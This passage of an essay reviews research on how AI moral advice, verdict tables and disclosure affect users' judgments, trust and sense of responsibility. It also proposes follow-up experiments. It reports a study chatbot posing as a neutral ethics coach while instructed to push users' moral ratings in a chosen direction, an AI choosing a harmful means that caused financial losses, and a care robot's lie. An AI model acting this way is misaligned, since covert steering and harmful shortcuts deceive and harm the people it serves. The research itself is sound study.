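The cadets first chose without advice. The advisor then recommended minimizing total deaths, which favored option 5, and they chose again. Finally, the advisor recommended minimizing civilian deaths, which favored option 1, and they chose a third time.

The first recommendation changed the choices of 30 cadets, and the median moved from 2 to 3. The second changed the choices of 34, all towards fewer civilian deaths, and the median went back to 2.

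The paper counts 14 of the first 30 as having made a lasting change because their final choice differed from their original one. This makes the first recommendation look more successful than it was. Of all 62 cadets, 19 ended up protecting civilians more than they had at the start, and only one ended up protecting them less. At least 13 of the 14 must therefore have ended up siding with the second recommendation, so the first had almost no lasting effect in its intended direction.

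Every cadet got the recommendations in the same order, so the effect of the last verdict's position can't be separated from the effect of its content. The cadets leaned towards protecting civilians before anyone advised them, and several wrote that soldiers, unlike civilians, had signed up to fight. To separate the two effects, half of the cadets would have to hear the case for civilians first. The study also had no group that chose three times without advice, so it couldn't measure how much people change their answers just because someone asks again.

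Wolff's fourth study suggests that the content of advice matters. Participants made a decision, read one piece of advice and decided again. They often changed their minds when the advice opposed their first decision. In sacrificial dilemmas, this was especially common among people who had first made the utilitarian choice. The order of recommendations cannot explain that difference, because participants received only one.

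*Robots in the moral loop* recommends that designers present competing values at the same time. This is sensible, but the experiment did not test it, because the cadets always got the two recommendations one after the other. A robot that speaks its verdicts aloud should at least give all of them before it asks for a decision. Varying which principle comes first would also keep any order effect from always favoring the same theory.

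### One verdict, with and without an argument

Designers show reasons beside the verdicts partly because they hope users will reflect on them. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether adding an argument changes the effect of a single verdict. Before judging the footbridge case, 1,269 people read a short exchange in which an advisor answered a question about sacrificing one person to save five. ChatGPT had written the answers in December 2022. Each participant read advice on only one side, either for or against the sacrifice, with or without several sentences of argument. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor".

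The table gives the percentage of people in each group who then thought it right to push the man.

| Advisor | Argument included? | Advised for the sacrifice | Advised against it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | no | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT | yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | no | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

In the study, published as *Justification optional*, judgments differed greatly depending on the advice, but including an argument had no detectable effect. ChatGPT's advice had a slightly larger effect without an argument, although the differences between the versions were not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives each comparison between the versions a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points, so the argument may still have had a small effect.

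Krügel and colleagues chose the footbridge case because advice had been surprisingly influential there in their earlier work, so the gap may well be smaller in other cases. They also excluded everyone who could not afterwards identify the advisor and the advice. The percentages therefore describe only people who had noticed what they read, and the effect on all users would probably be smaller. Every group received advice, so the study does not show how far advice for or against the push moved people from the judgment they would have made alone. Most people in other studies reject the push, which suggests that advice in favor of it moved participants further than advice against it.

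The arguments did make ChatGPT's advice seem more plausible. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated its plausibility 3.95 on average with an argument and 3.29 without. Among those who followed advice that came with an argument, people who thought it came from ChatGPT found it more plausible than people who thought the same words came from a moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79), although they gave ChatGPT less moral authority (2.79 against 3.19). Krügel and colleagues suspect that people accept advice to escape a difficult choice and then look for a justification. In their view, ChatGPT has too little authority to justify the decision, so people credit it with a good argument instead.

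That explanation fits the ratings, but the experiment did not test it directly. The percentages also do not rule out that some people reflected, since an argument that persuaded some people and put off equally many others would leave them unchanged.

Even so, the result is evidence against the hope that giving a reason with a verdict is enough to make users reflect. The reason improved people's opinion of the advice but had no detectable effect on whether they followed it. A designer who asked users only whether the explanations were plausible would wrongly conclude that they were guiding users' judgments.

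If people follow moral advice to escape from a dilemma, a table of conflicting verdicts, unlike a single recommendation, gives them no easy way to do so. They might think harder, choose the verdict they already agree with, or ignore the table. An overall recommendation under the table would make escape easy again.

Some evidence also suggests that disagreement alone does not improve reasoning. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) compared group discussions of moral questions that included a supportive AI teammate, a contrarian one or no AI. The researchers scored what people said according to whether they backed up or qualified their claims. The average was 0.86 with the supportive AI, 0.77 with the contrarian one and 0.76 without AI. Only the supportive AI differed significantly from no AI, and the overall difference was borderline (p = .045). A contrarian teammate is not the same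 as a second ethical theory, but designers should not assume that opposition is enough to make people think.

*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) compared Delphi, a program that gives moral verdicts, with MEC, a method that combines models of several ethical theories. Annotators thought neither would help experts or laypeople deliberate, because neither explains its choices. One annotator, though, expected MEC to guide users more appropriately because it refers to more than one theory. These are the annotators' opinions about what would help, but the footbridge experiment shows that people can value an argument that has no detectable effect on their judgment.

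### Whether both sides have equal influence

Principles given equal space in a table may not influence users equally. In Wolff's first study, participants read nine sacrificial dilemmas of varying difficulty, with advice from an AI or a human and some explanation. Deontological advice reliably led to more deontological choices, while utilitarian advice had little effect. In the second study, which used twenty everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and egoistic advice changed people's decisions. The effect depended on how socially close the people in the dilemma were.

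The first study conflicts with the footbridge experiment, in which at least 70% of the people who read utilitarian advice approved of the push. It also conflicts with the first round of the cadet experiment, in which about half of the cadets changed their choice after advice to minimize total deaths. Wolff used nine dilemmas, so the first study's result depends less on one story, whereas Krügel and colleagues used one case in which they already expected a strong effect. The cadets could also move by one step on a five-point scale, which is easier than switching from refusing a sacrifice to accepting it.

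*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) supports Wolff's finding with a much broader sample of 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants moved their judgments towards an AI's advice, especially when the advice was deontological. Together, the results suggest that users will often give more weight to a deontological "forbidden" than to a utilitarian "permitted" beside it. But these participants did not see the two verdicts in one table, so how large any imbalance would be in that format is unknown.

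A system can also seem balanced while pushing users in one direction. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) includes the instructions for a chatbot told to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position". Users rated how immoral an event was on a scale from 1 to 9. The chatbot then had about five minutes to raise a rating below 5 or lower a rating above 5, using questions and comparisons rather than open criticism. It was to raise low ratings by bringing up things like foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives, and lower high ones by bringing up the person's motives and the pressure of the situation. Each consideration might be reasonable, but the chatbot chose it to move the user's rating in a particular direction.

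Advice that offers several perspectives can still be one-sided. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), people first judged the switch and footbridge cases, then read AI-written arguments against their judgments from five different perspectives. The researchers told participants that the AI had not found their judgment to be wrong, but all five perspectives still opposed it. A multi-theory reasoner can also give users a one-sided picture if its designer selects principles that happen to agree, even if every row it shows is accurate.

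### Distrusting an advisor and following it anyway

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four preregistered studies of trust with 2,604 people in the UK. In the first, 1,008 participants saw either two AI advisors or two human ones. One advisor gave a utilitarian answer to one dilemma, and the other gave a non-utilitarian answer to a different dilemma. Each answer came with a one-sentence appeal to a principle.

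In some of the dilemmas, the harm was a means to saving others. For example, someone hiding from soldiers has to decide whether to smother a baby whose crying would give everyone away. In other dilemmas, the harm was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from a room with several people into a room with one.

Participants trusted the AI advisors less than the human ones, even when the advice was the same. They trusted utilitarian advisors less than non-utilitarian ones when the harm was a means to an end, but more when it was a side effect. After Myers and Everett controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice, participants trusted the non-utilitarian advisors slightly more in both kinds of case. Agreement predicted trust much more strongly (standardized coefficients of 0.48 and 0.58) than the type of advice did (0.09).

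In the second study, with 1,030 people, the loss of trust depended on the kind of utilitarian advice. The study added dilemmas about helping strangers. In one, an engineer plans to spend a week rebuilding houses for people in need, but her mother is lonely and housebound after an operation. Participants had less trust in the advisor who recommended the greater good, but mostly because they disagreed with the recommendation. Once Myers and Everett controlled for this disagreement, the difference disappeared. The difference remained for advisors who recommended killing one person to save others, and it was larger for human advisors than for AI. People expected utilitarian advice from an AI, which may be why they held it against the AI less.

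Participants were also less confident that they would agree with an AI's future advice than with a human's, even when they agreed with its current advice. A verdict table might reduce this doubt if it stated the rule behind each verdict, since users could then work out what the rule would permit in the next case. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Lower trust did not stop people from taking the advice. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures*, people trusted human advisors more than AI, particularly when the advice was utilitarian, but still moved their judgments towards what the AI recommended. In the smaller cadet experiment, the first recommendation changed the choices of 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human, almost the same proportion. Several in the robot group still questioned the robot's moral competence, and one wrote, "I do not trust the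 morals of a computer." With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in influence, but Wolff also found no meaningful difference between AI and human advice across four studies.

One possible explanation is that advice draws attention to something the user had neglected, such as the number of people who would die. Users can take that consideration seriously even if they have a low opinion of the advisor. Krügel and colleagues prefer another explanation, that people want relief from a hard choice and do not much care where it comes from. Either way, users' trust ratings do not show whether a system's advice will influence them.

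Disclosure has the same limitation, since telling people that advice comes from an AI may make them more suspicious without making them less likely to follow it. In a study summarized by Rotterdam School of Management, people who knew that unethical advice came from an AI behaved no differently from people who did not. In the footbridge experiment, the advice also had about the same effect whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a moral advisor. A label such as "generated by AI" is worth including for honesty, but designers should not rely on it to make users think for themselves.

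Trust can also grow quickly. Penn Today, a University of Pennsylvania news site, describes a 2026 paper by Terwiesch, Nave and Meincke of the Wharton School on ethical advice and source disclosure. They compared ChatGPT's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an advice column for *The New York Times*. People who did not know the source preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time. In another experiment, participants who had been reluctant to take a chatbot's advice became more willing after seeing the quality of its reasoning.

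Appiah attributes the result to the chatbot being persuasive and having found a "cultural average". If he is right, a single polished answer appeals to users partly because it hides the disagreement that a verdict table is supposed to show. People used to such answers may find the table less satisfying, even if it is more informative.

### What a utilitarian row does to the rest of the table

If people distrust advisors who recommend sacrificing someone, it is plausible, but untested, that a utilitarian row might make them distrust the whole table. The closest evidence is the last study by Myers and Everett, in which 377 people saw a table much like a verdict table, with advisors as rows and cases as columns. In the original case, an armed man has planted a bomb and will cancel the explosion only if an employee, James, kills a random colleague. The question answered below is whether James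 should kill the colleague.

| Advisor | James could save 5 others | Julie, not James, could save 5 others | James could save about 1,000 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always utilitarian | yes | yes | yes |
| Never utilitarian | no | no | no |
| Responds to the number of lives | no | no | yes |
| Responds to an irrelevant detail | no | yes | no |

The participants did not know which advisors were human and which were AI. Trust was highest in the advisor that always refused and lowest in the one that changed its answer for an irrelevant reason. Trust in the other two fell in between and did not differ significantly. When asked which advisor was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% chose the one that was always utilitarian. In an earlier version with 189 people, three advisors and the crying-baby case, trust was also highest in the advisor that always refused and lowest in the erratic one.

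Myers and Everett conclude that people generally trust consistent advisors more. The simple comparisons only partly support this, because people did not trust the consistently utilitarian advisor significantly more than the one that changed its answer when 1,000 lives were at stake.

Participants rated each advisor separately, so the study cannot show how they would have rated a single system that displayed all four rows. They might have blamed the system for including a principle that recommends killing, seen the utilitarian row as one opinion among several, or trusted the system more because it did not hide an opinion they disliked.

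The low rating of the erratic advisor suggests a different risk. A multi-theory reasoner labels the same act "permitted" in one row and "forbidden" in the next, so a user who overlooks the names of the principles could mistake it for a single, inconsistent advisor. Each principle is consistent from case to case, which is easier to see when the table includes several cases. Neither this risk nor the effect of the utilitarian row has been tested.

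### An experiment with the whole display

The missing comparison would not be difficult to run. Participants would judge the footbridge case after seeing one of five displays:

- no advice
- the utilitarian verdict alone
- the do-no-harm verdict alone
- both verdicts, with the utilitarian one first
- both verdicts, with the do-no-harm one first.

All the verdicts would come with reasons. With about 170 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 65% approval. If the groups that saw both verdicts answered much like the group without advice, the verdicts would seem to cancel out. If they answered much like the do-no-harm group, whichever verdict came first, the do-no-harm verdict would be dominant. A difference between the two groups that saw both verdicts would be an effect of order.

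Conflicting verdicts might make both supporters and opponents of the push more convinced, and averages could hide this because the overall percentage would stay the same. To detect it, researchers also need people's judgments from before they see the verdicts. But people who have already given an answer may stick to it to be consistent, so it would be best to ask only half of each group beforehand.

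Whether people change their judgment doesn't show whether they reflected on it. Researchers could ask participants for the best reason *against* their final judgment and see whether those who saw both verdicts gave better reasons. They could also use a prediction test to check whether participants understood the principles. The experiment in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* included questionnaires on mood and mental effort because the researchers expected advice that contradicts people's own choice to cause inner tension. The same questionnaires would show whether a table of conflicting verdicts is unpleasant or tiring to use.

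Testing how a utilitarian row affects trust requires a second comparison. Removing the row would also remove the conflict, so either change could explain a difference in trust. One solution is to replace the row with one for the Pareto principle, which also permits pushing the man, since neither pushing nor refraining dominates the other. If the display covers only the push, both versions contain one "permitted" and one "forbidden", and only the reason for "permitted" differs. The Pareto explanation would have to be about as clear and as long as the utilitarian one, or people might distrust it because they found it confusing.

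Participants would rate their trust in each row and in the system as a whole. If the utilitarian version got a lower rating only for its own row, designers could include that row without worrying that it would reduce trust in the others. If the whole system got a lower rating, designers would have to weigh that loss of trust against the drawback of hiding a major ethical theory from the user.

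## Who users hold responsible

Suppose a nurse reads the conflicting verdicts on the care robot's lie and lets the robot tell it. Mr. Smith finds out and refuses any more help from the staff. Researchers can ask the nurse to rate how responsible she feels, and his family to rate how responsible they hold her and how much they blame the robot or its manufacturer. These ratings all measure forms of perceived responsibility, and studies often merge them, but they can differ. The nurse may feel that the decision was out of her hands while the family blame her for everything. The ratings don't determine who is actually responsible, which is a question for ethics and law.

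### How responsible people feel when options disappear

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather or a broken camera. In each situation, six possible actions appeared on the screen ten seconds after an alarm, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI grayed out actions as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the first nine situations, the right action was always among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had a failure to judge.

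Participants then rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. People with one action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six (H = 98.87, p < .001, for the overall effect). The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from each other. People with only one action also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about it.

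Ratings of the system developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups. The paper's abstract says the same about the system's responsibility, but the results section reports a small effect (H = 11.35, p < .01), with a difference between the one-action and six-action groups. It does not state which of these two groups held the system more responsible. The effect was far smaller than the effect on people's own responsibility, so there is no clear sign that people in the one-action group shifted responsibility to the system or its developer.

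People with six available actions felt more responsible for the last crash than people with one, although nobody could have prevented it. Felt responsibility therefore seems to depend on the experience of choosing, and a designer could increase it without giving users any real control. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". A verdict table could also contain a pseudo-choice if the designer added a principle that no user would act on, just to give every act some support.

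The experiment suggests that a display should leave at least two acts defensible. If a bystander sees only the utilitarian verdicts, throwing the switch is the only approved act. Adding the do-no-harm row gives some support to leaving the switch alone. If the drone results carried over, adding that row would be enough to keep the bystander feeling responsible, and further rows would make little difference.

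That is an inference, and it has several gaps. The AI in the experiment removed actions, but a bystander who has read that refraining is forbidden can still refrain, so the experiment does not even show that a single verdict makes people feel less responsible. The drone overseers also got no arguments for the remaining actions, while a verdict table gives a reason for each verdict, which users can cite afterwards. The experiment most closely matches a robot that blocks every act its principle forbids.

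In the drone task, people restricted to one action made better decisions than everyone else. When ethical principles conflict, there is no agreed right answer, so a designer who shows only one verdict cannot claim that this improves users' decisions.

### Handing the decision to an AI

People who do not want to be responsible for a decision can also delegate it. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied this at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in two experiments with about 5,640 people. Participants chose between a default $5 donation for one child's mosquito net and a $7 donation for vitamin A for seven children. Before choosing, some could delegate the decision to an AI and others could delegate it to another participant. Anyone who delegated would not learn which donation the delegate made.

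In the first experiment, with 800 people who were mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the other participant. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the US, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Making the donation real instead of hypothetical in the second experiment increased delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7% but reduced delegation to a person from 20.7% to 15.9%. Hüholt and Szech take this as evidence that people use the AI to shift responsibility.

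People who delegated rated their responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale, and a further 0.24 points lower if the delegate was an AI. This rating combines how responsible people felt, how responsible they wanted to be, and how strong a moral obligation they felt to decide. Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that it is unclear whether delegating lowered the ratings, since people who want less responsibility may delegate more.

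Participants also seemed to adjust their opinion of the AI. On a five-point scale, those who could delegate to it rated its ability to make such decisions 2.81 on average when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person rated it 2.47 in both cases. Participants were assigned to these versions at random, so differences in earlier opinions are unlikely to explain the result. Hüholt and Szech argue that people inflated their ratings of the AI to justify using it.

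That is plausible, but the effect was small (0.17 standard deviations), and real donations may also have made people think harder about an AI they could actually use. The reasons people gave are also ambiguous. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4% and 44%. People could sincerely believe that the AI decides better, or they could be using that as an excuse.

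The AI in this study gave no verdicts or reasons, and participants never saw its decision. The nearest equivalent in a multi-theory reasoner is an overall answer below the table of verdicts. Without that answer, users can't delegate the decision to the reasoner. But people who found the decision hard were more likely to delegate it. In the second experiment, 41.0% of those who called it "very difficult" did so, compared with 16.8% of those who called it "very easy". If conflicting verdicts make a case look harder, some users may take it to another program that gives them a single answer.

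### How observers treat someone who took advice

Observers may not accept advice as an excuse. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested this with real money. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice in favor of one option, written by a person or by GPT-4, and the others read none.

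A representative US sample of 633 evaluators could then punish these choices by spending up to 20 of their own points on each decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. Evaluators learned which option the advice favored and who or what had written it, but did not read the advice itself. Each evaluator judged every combination of advice and behavior. The table shows the average number of points they spent punishing the selfish choice.

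| Advice the decision-maker had read | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| To keep everything | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| To give to the charity | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Without advice, the punishment was 5.41. Advice to be selfish reduced it by about a fifth, while ignoring advice to give increased it. It made no detectable difference whether the advice came from a person or an AI, and the margins of error rule out a difference of more than about half a point.

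Evaluators also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all on the decision-maker) to 100 (all on the advisor). The average was 27, so they placed most of it on the decision-maker. When someone had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human advisor and 35.7 for an AI. Evaluators thus held people who followed an AI slightly more responsible than people who followed a human, but did not punish them more. Leib and colleagues describe the responsibility results as exploratory.

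The scale makes it hard to keep the three questions apart, because giving the advisor more responsibility automatically leaves less for the decision-maker. Mr. Smith's family might hold both the nurse and the robot's maker fully responsible, which separate ratings can record but a single scale cannot.

Each decision-maker in this experiment got at most one piece of advice. Someone who had read advice on both sides and then kept the money would have followed one piece and ignored the other. If the two effects added up, evaluators would spend about 5.05 points on punishment, close to the 5.41 they spent when there was no advice. But they might be harsher on someone who had seen the objection and gone ahead, or more lenient when both options have a serious moral argument behind them. In a follow-up survey, people clearly saw keeping everything as the more selfish option, so this was not a dilemma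 like the trolley case.

### Blame for the system and its makers

*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) measured how much people blame an advisor for moral advice. Participants read about a repairman in a coal mine who sees a runaway train carrying four miners towards a wall. He can switch it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. He asks his assistant, a human or a robot, who advises him either to switch the train or not to. Participants rated how much blame the assistant deserved for this advice, from 0 to 10.

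| Advisor | Advised switching the train | Advised not switching it |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.30 | 3.39 |
| Robot | 4.16 | 5.26 |

People blamed the robot more than the human advisor overall, and the data favored a difference between the two by about 122 to 1 (a Bayes factor of 122). The evidence for a difference was very strong when the advice was not to switch (70 to 1) but inconclusive when it was to switch. The robot's two averages suggest that people blamed it more for advising against the switch than for advising it, but this evidence was also inconclusive (1.35 to 1). So a robot that reported only a do-no-harm verdict might get more blame than a person who gave the same advice, but it is less clear that adopting the utilitarian principle would reduce the blame.

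Starr and colleagues calculated these averages after excluding the 38.9% of the robot group who rejected the idea of blaming a robot. If all of those people had been counted as assigning zero blame, the robot's average would have been lower than the human's. This suggests that many people do not blame a robot for its advice at all, while others blame it more than they would blame a person.

Participants also gave their ratings before the repairman had decided, so nobody had yet died because of the advice. They did not divide blame between the advisor, the repairman and the robot's manufacturer, so it is unclear whether blaming the robot made anyone else seem less responsible.

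People may blame a system more when it acts by itself. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user gave an AI a harmless goal, and the AI caused financial losses by choosing a harmful way to reach it. Participants blamed the AI more than the user. This result applies better to a care robot that chooses by itself to lie than to a multi-theory reasoner that only displays verdicts and leaves the user to act.

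People can blame a system without holding its makers responsible. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people to act as jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam and the deletion of business data. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. All participants then learned that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI.

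Among the 97 judgments that had assigned some blame to the AI, the victim's or the user's share grew in 73% after participants learned the legal rule. Some of this is arithmetic, because removing the AI means the others' combined share has to grow. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Scaling up the first three in proportion gives about 12%, 47% and 41%, but the participant chose 25%, 30% and 45%, which reduced the company's share. After correcting for proportional scaling, 27% of the judgments still moved extra blame to the victim or the user. No group answered twice without learning the legal rule, so part of the change may just be people giving inconsistent answers.

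If a questionnaire about responsibility for moral advice lists "the system" as a possible target, participants may assign it blame that they would otherwise assign to the user. To measure this effect, researchers could give half of the participants a version that lists the system and the other half a version that doesn't.

A robot may be able to reduce disapproval by justifying its act, which means stating the norm or value the act upheld as well as why it acted. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 people in total. Justifications reduced moral disapproval of a robot and restored trust more than mere explanations did, even among people who disagreed with its act. People still blamed the robot for breaking a particular norm, but credited it with being able to make trustworthy decisions.

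By that definition, "pulling the lever causes person 2's death" is only an explanation. It becomes a justification for refraining when the display adds the rule that one should not cause harm, which is another reason to print each principle's rule beside its name. However, the robots in these experiments justified their own acts, whereas a verdict table contains justifications for and against what the user does. The nurse could cite the utilitarian row in defense of the lie, and Mr. Smith's family could cite the double-effect row against her.

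### An invitation to decide or an excuse

A table of conflicting verdicts might make users feel responsible for their decision, or it might give them an excuse. Because the system has not settled the case, users have to choose between two defensible acts, and they may feel responsible for the choice, as the drone overseers did when they had two or more actions to choose from. But they could also excuse either choice by pointing to a row that permits it. People who followed selfish advice were punished less, which suggests that observers might partly accept this excuse.

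The Karlsruhe study includes a task suited to testing these predictions. In one version, participants decided which of two donation vouchers to destroy. If they did nothing, seven children would lose vitamin A, and if they intervened, one child would lose a mosquito net instead. The task has the structure of the trolley case, and either choice means a real loss for somebody. In a model that counts only the number of children, the utilitarian principle requires participants to intervene and do-no-harm forbids it.

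Researchers could randomly assign participants to one of five groups:

- no verdicts
- the utilitarian verdicts alone
- the do-no-harm verdicts alone
- both sets of verdicts before choosing
- both sets of verdicts, but only after choosing.

Everyone would make the decision personally, then give separate ratings of their own responsibility for the lost donation, the system's and its makers'.

The key comparison is between people who saw both sets of verdicts before choosing and people who saw only one. If the table makes users see the decision as their own, those who saw both should feel *more* responsible. If it gives them an excuse, they should feel *less* responsible, because a single principle excuses only the people who follow it, while the table can excuse everyone. With 150 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations.

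The group without verdicts is still necessary because people who saw both sets might feel more responsible than those who saw one but less than those who saw none. The table would then still serve as an excuse, though a weaker one than a single verdict. The group that sees the verdicts after choosing would isolate this effect, since the table could not have influenced their choice. If they felt less responsible than people who saw no verdicts, they were probably using the table to excuse what they had already done.

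Other participants, acting as observers, would learn what each user had read and chosen, then rate how responsible the user was and decide whether to pay to punish them. Their answers may differ from the users' own. For example, a table could make users feel excused but make observers stricter because the users had read the objection to their choice and ignored it.

A weakness of the voucher task is that participants gain nothing from either choice, so they have little need for an excuse. A second version could use the choice from the punishment experiment, where people could keep 100 points or give 40 of them to charity. Do-no-harm permits keeping everything because that causes no harm, but the utilitarian principle forbids it if a point does more good at the charity than for the participant. If people who saw both verdicts kept the money more often than people who saw none, and also felt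 less responsible for doing so, that would support the excuse prediction in the cases where users have the most to gain from an excuse.
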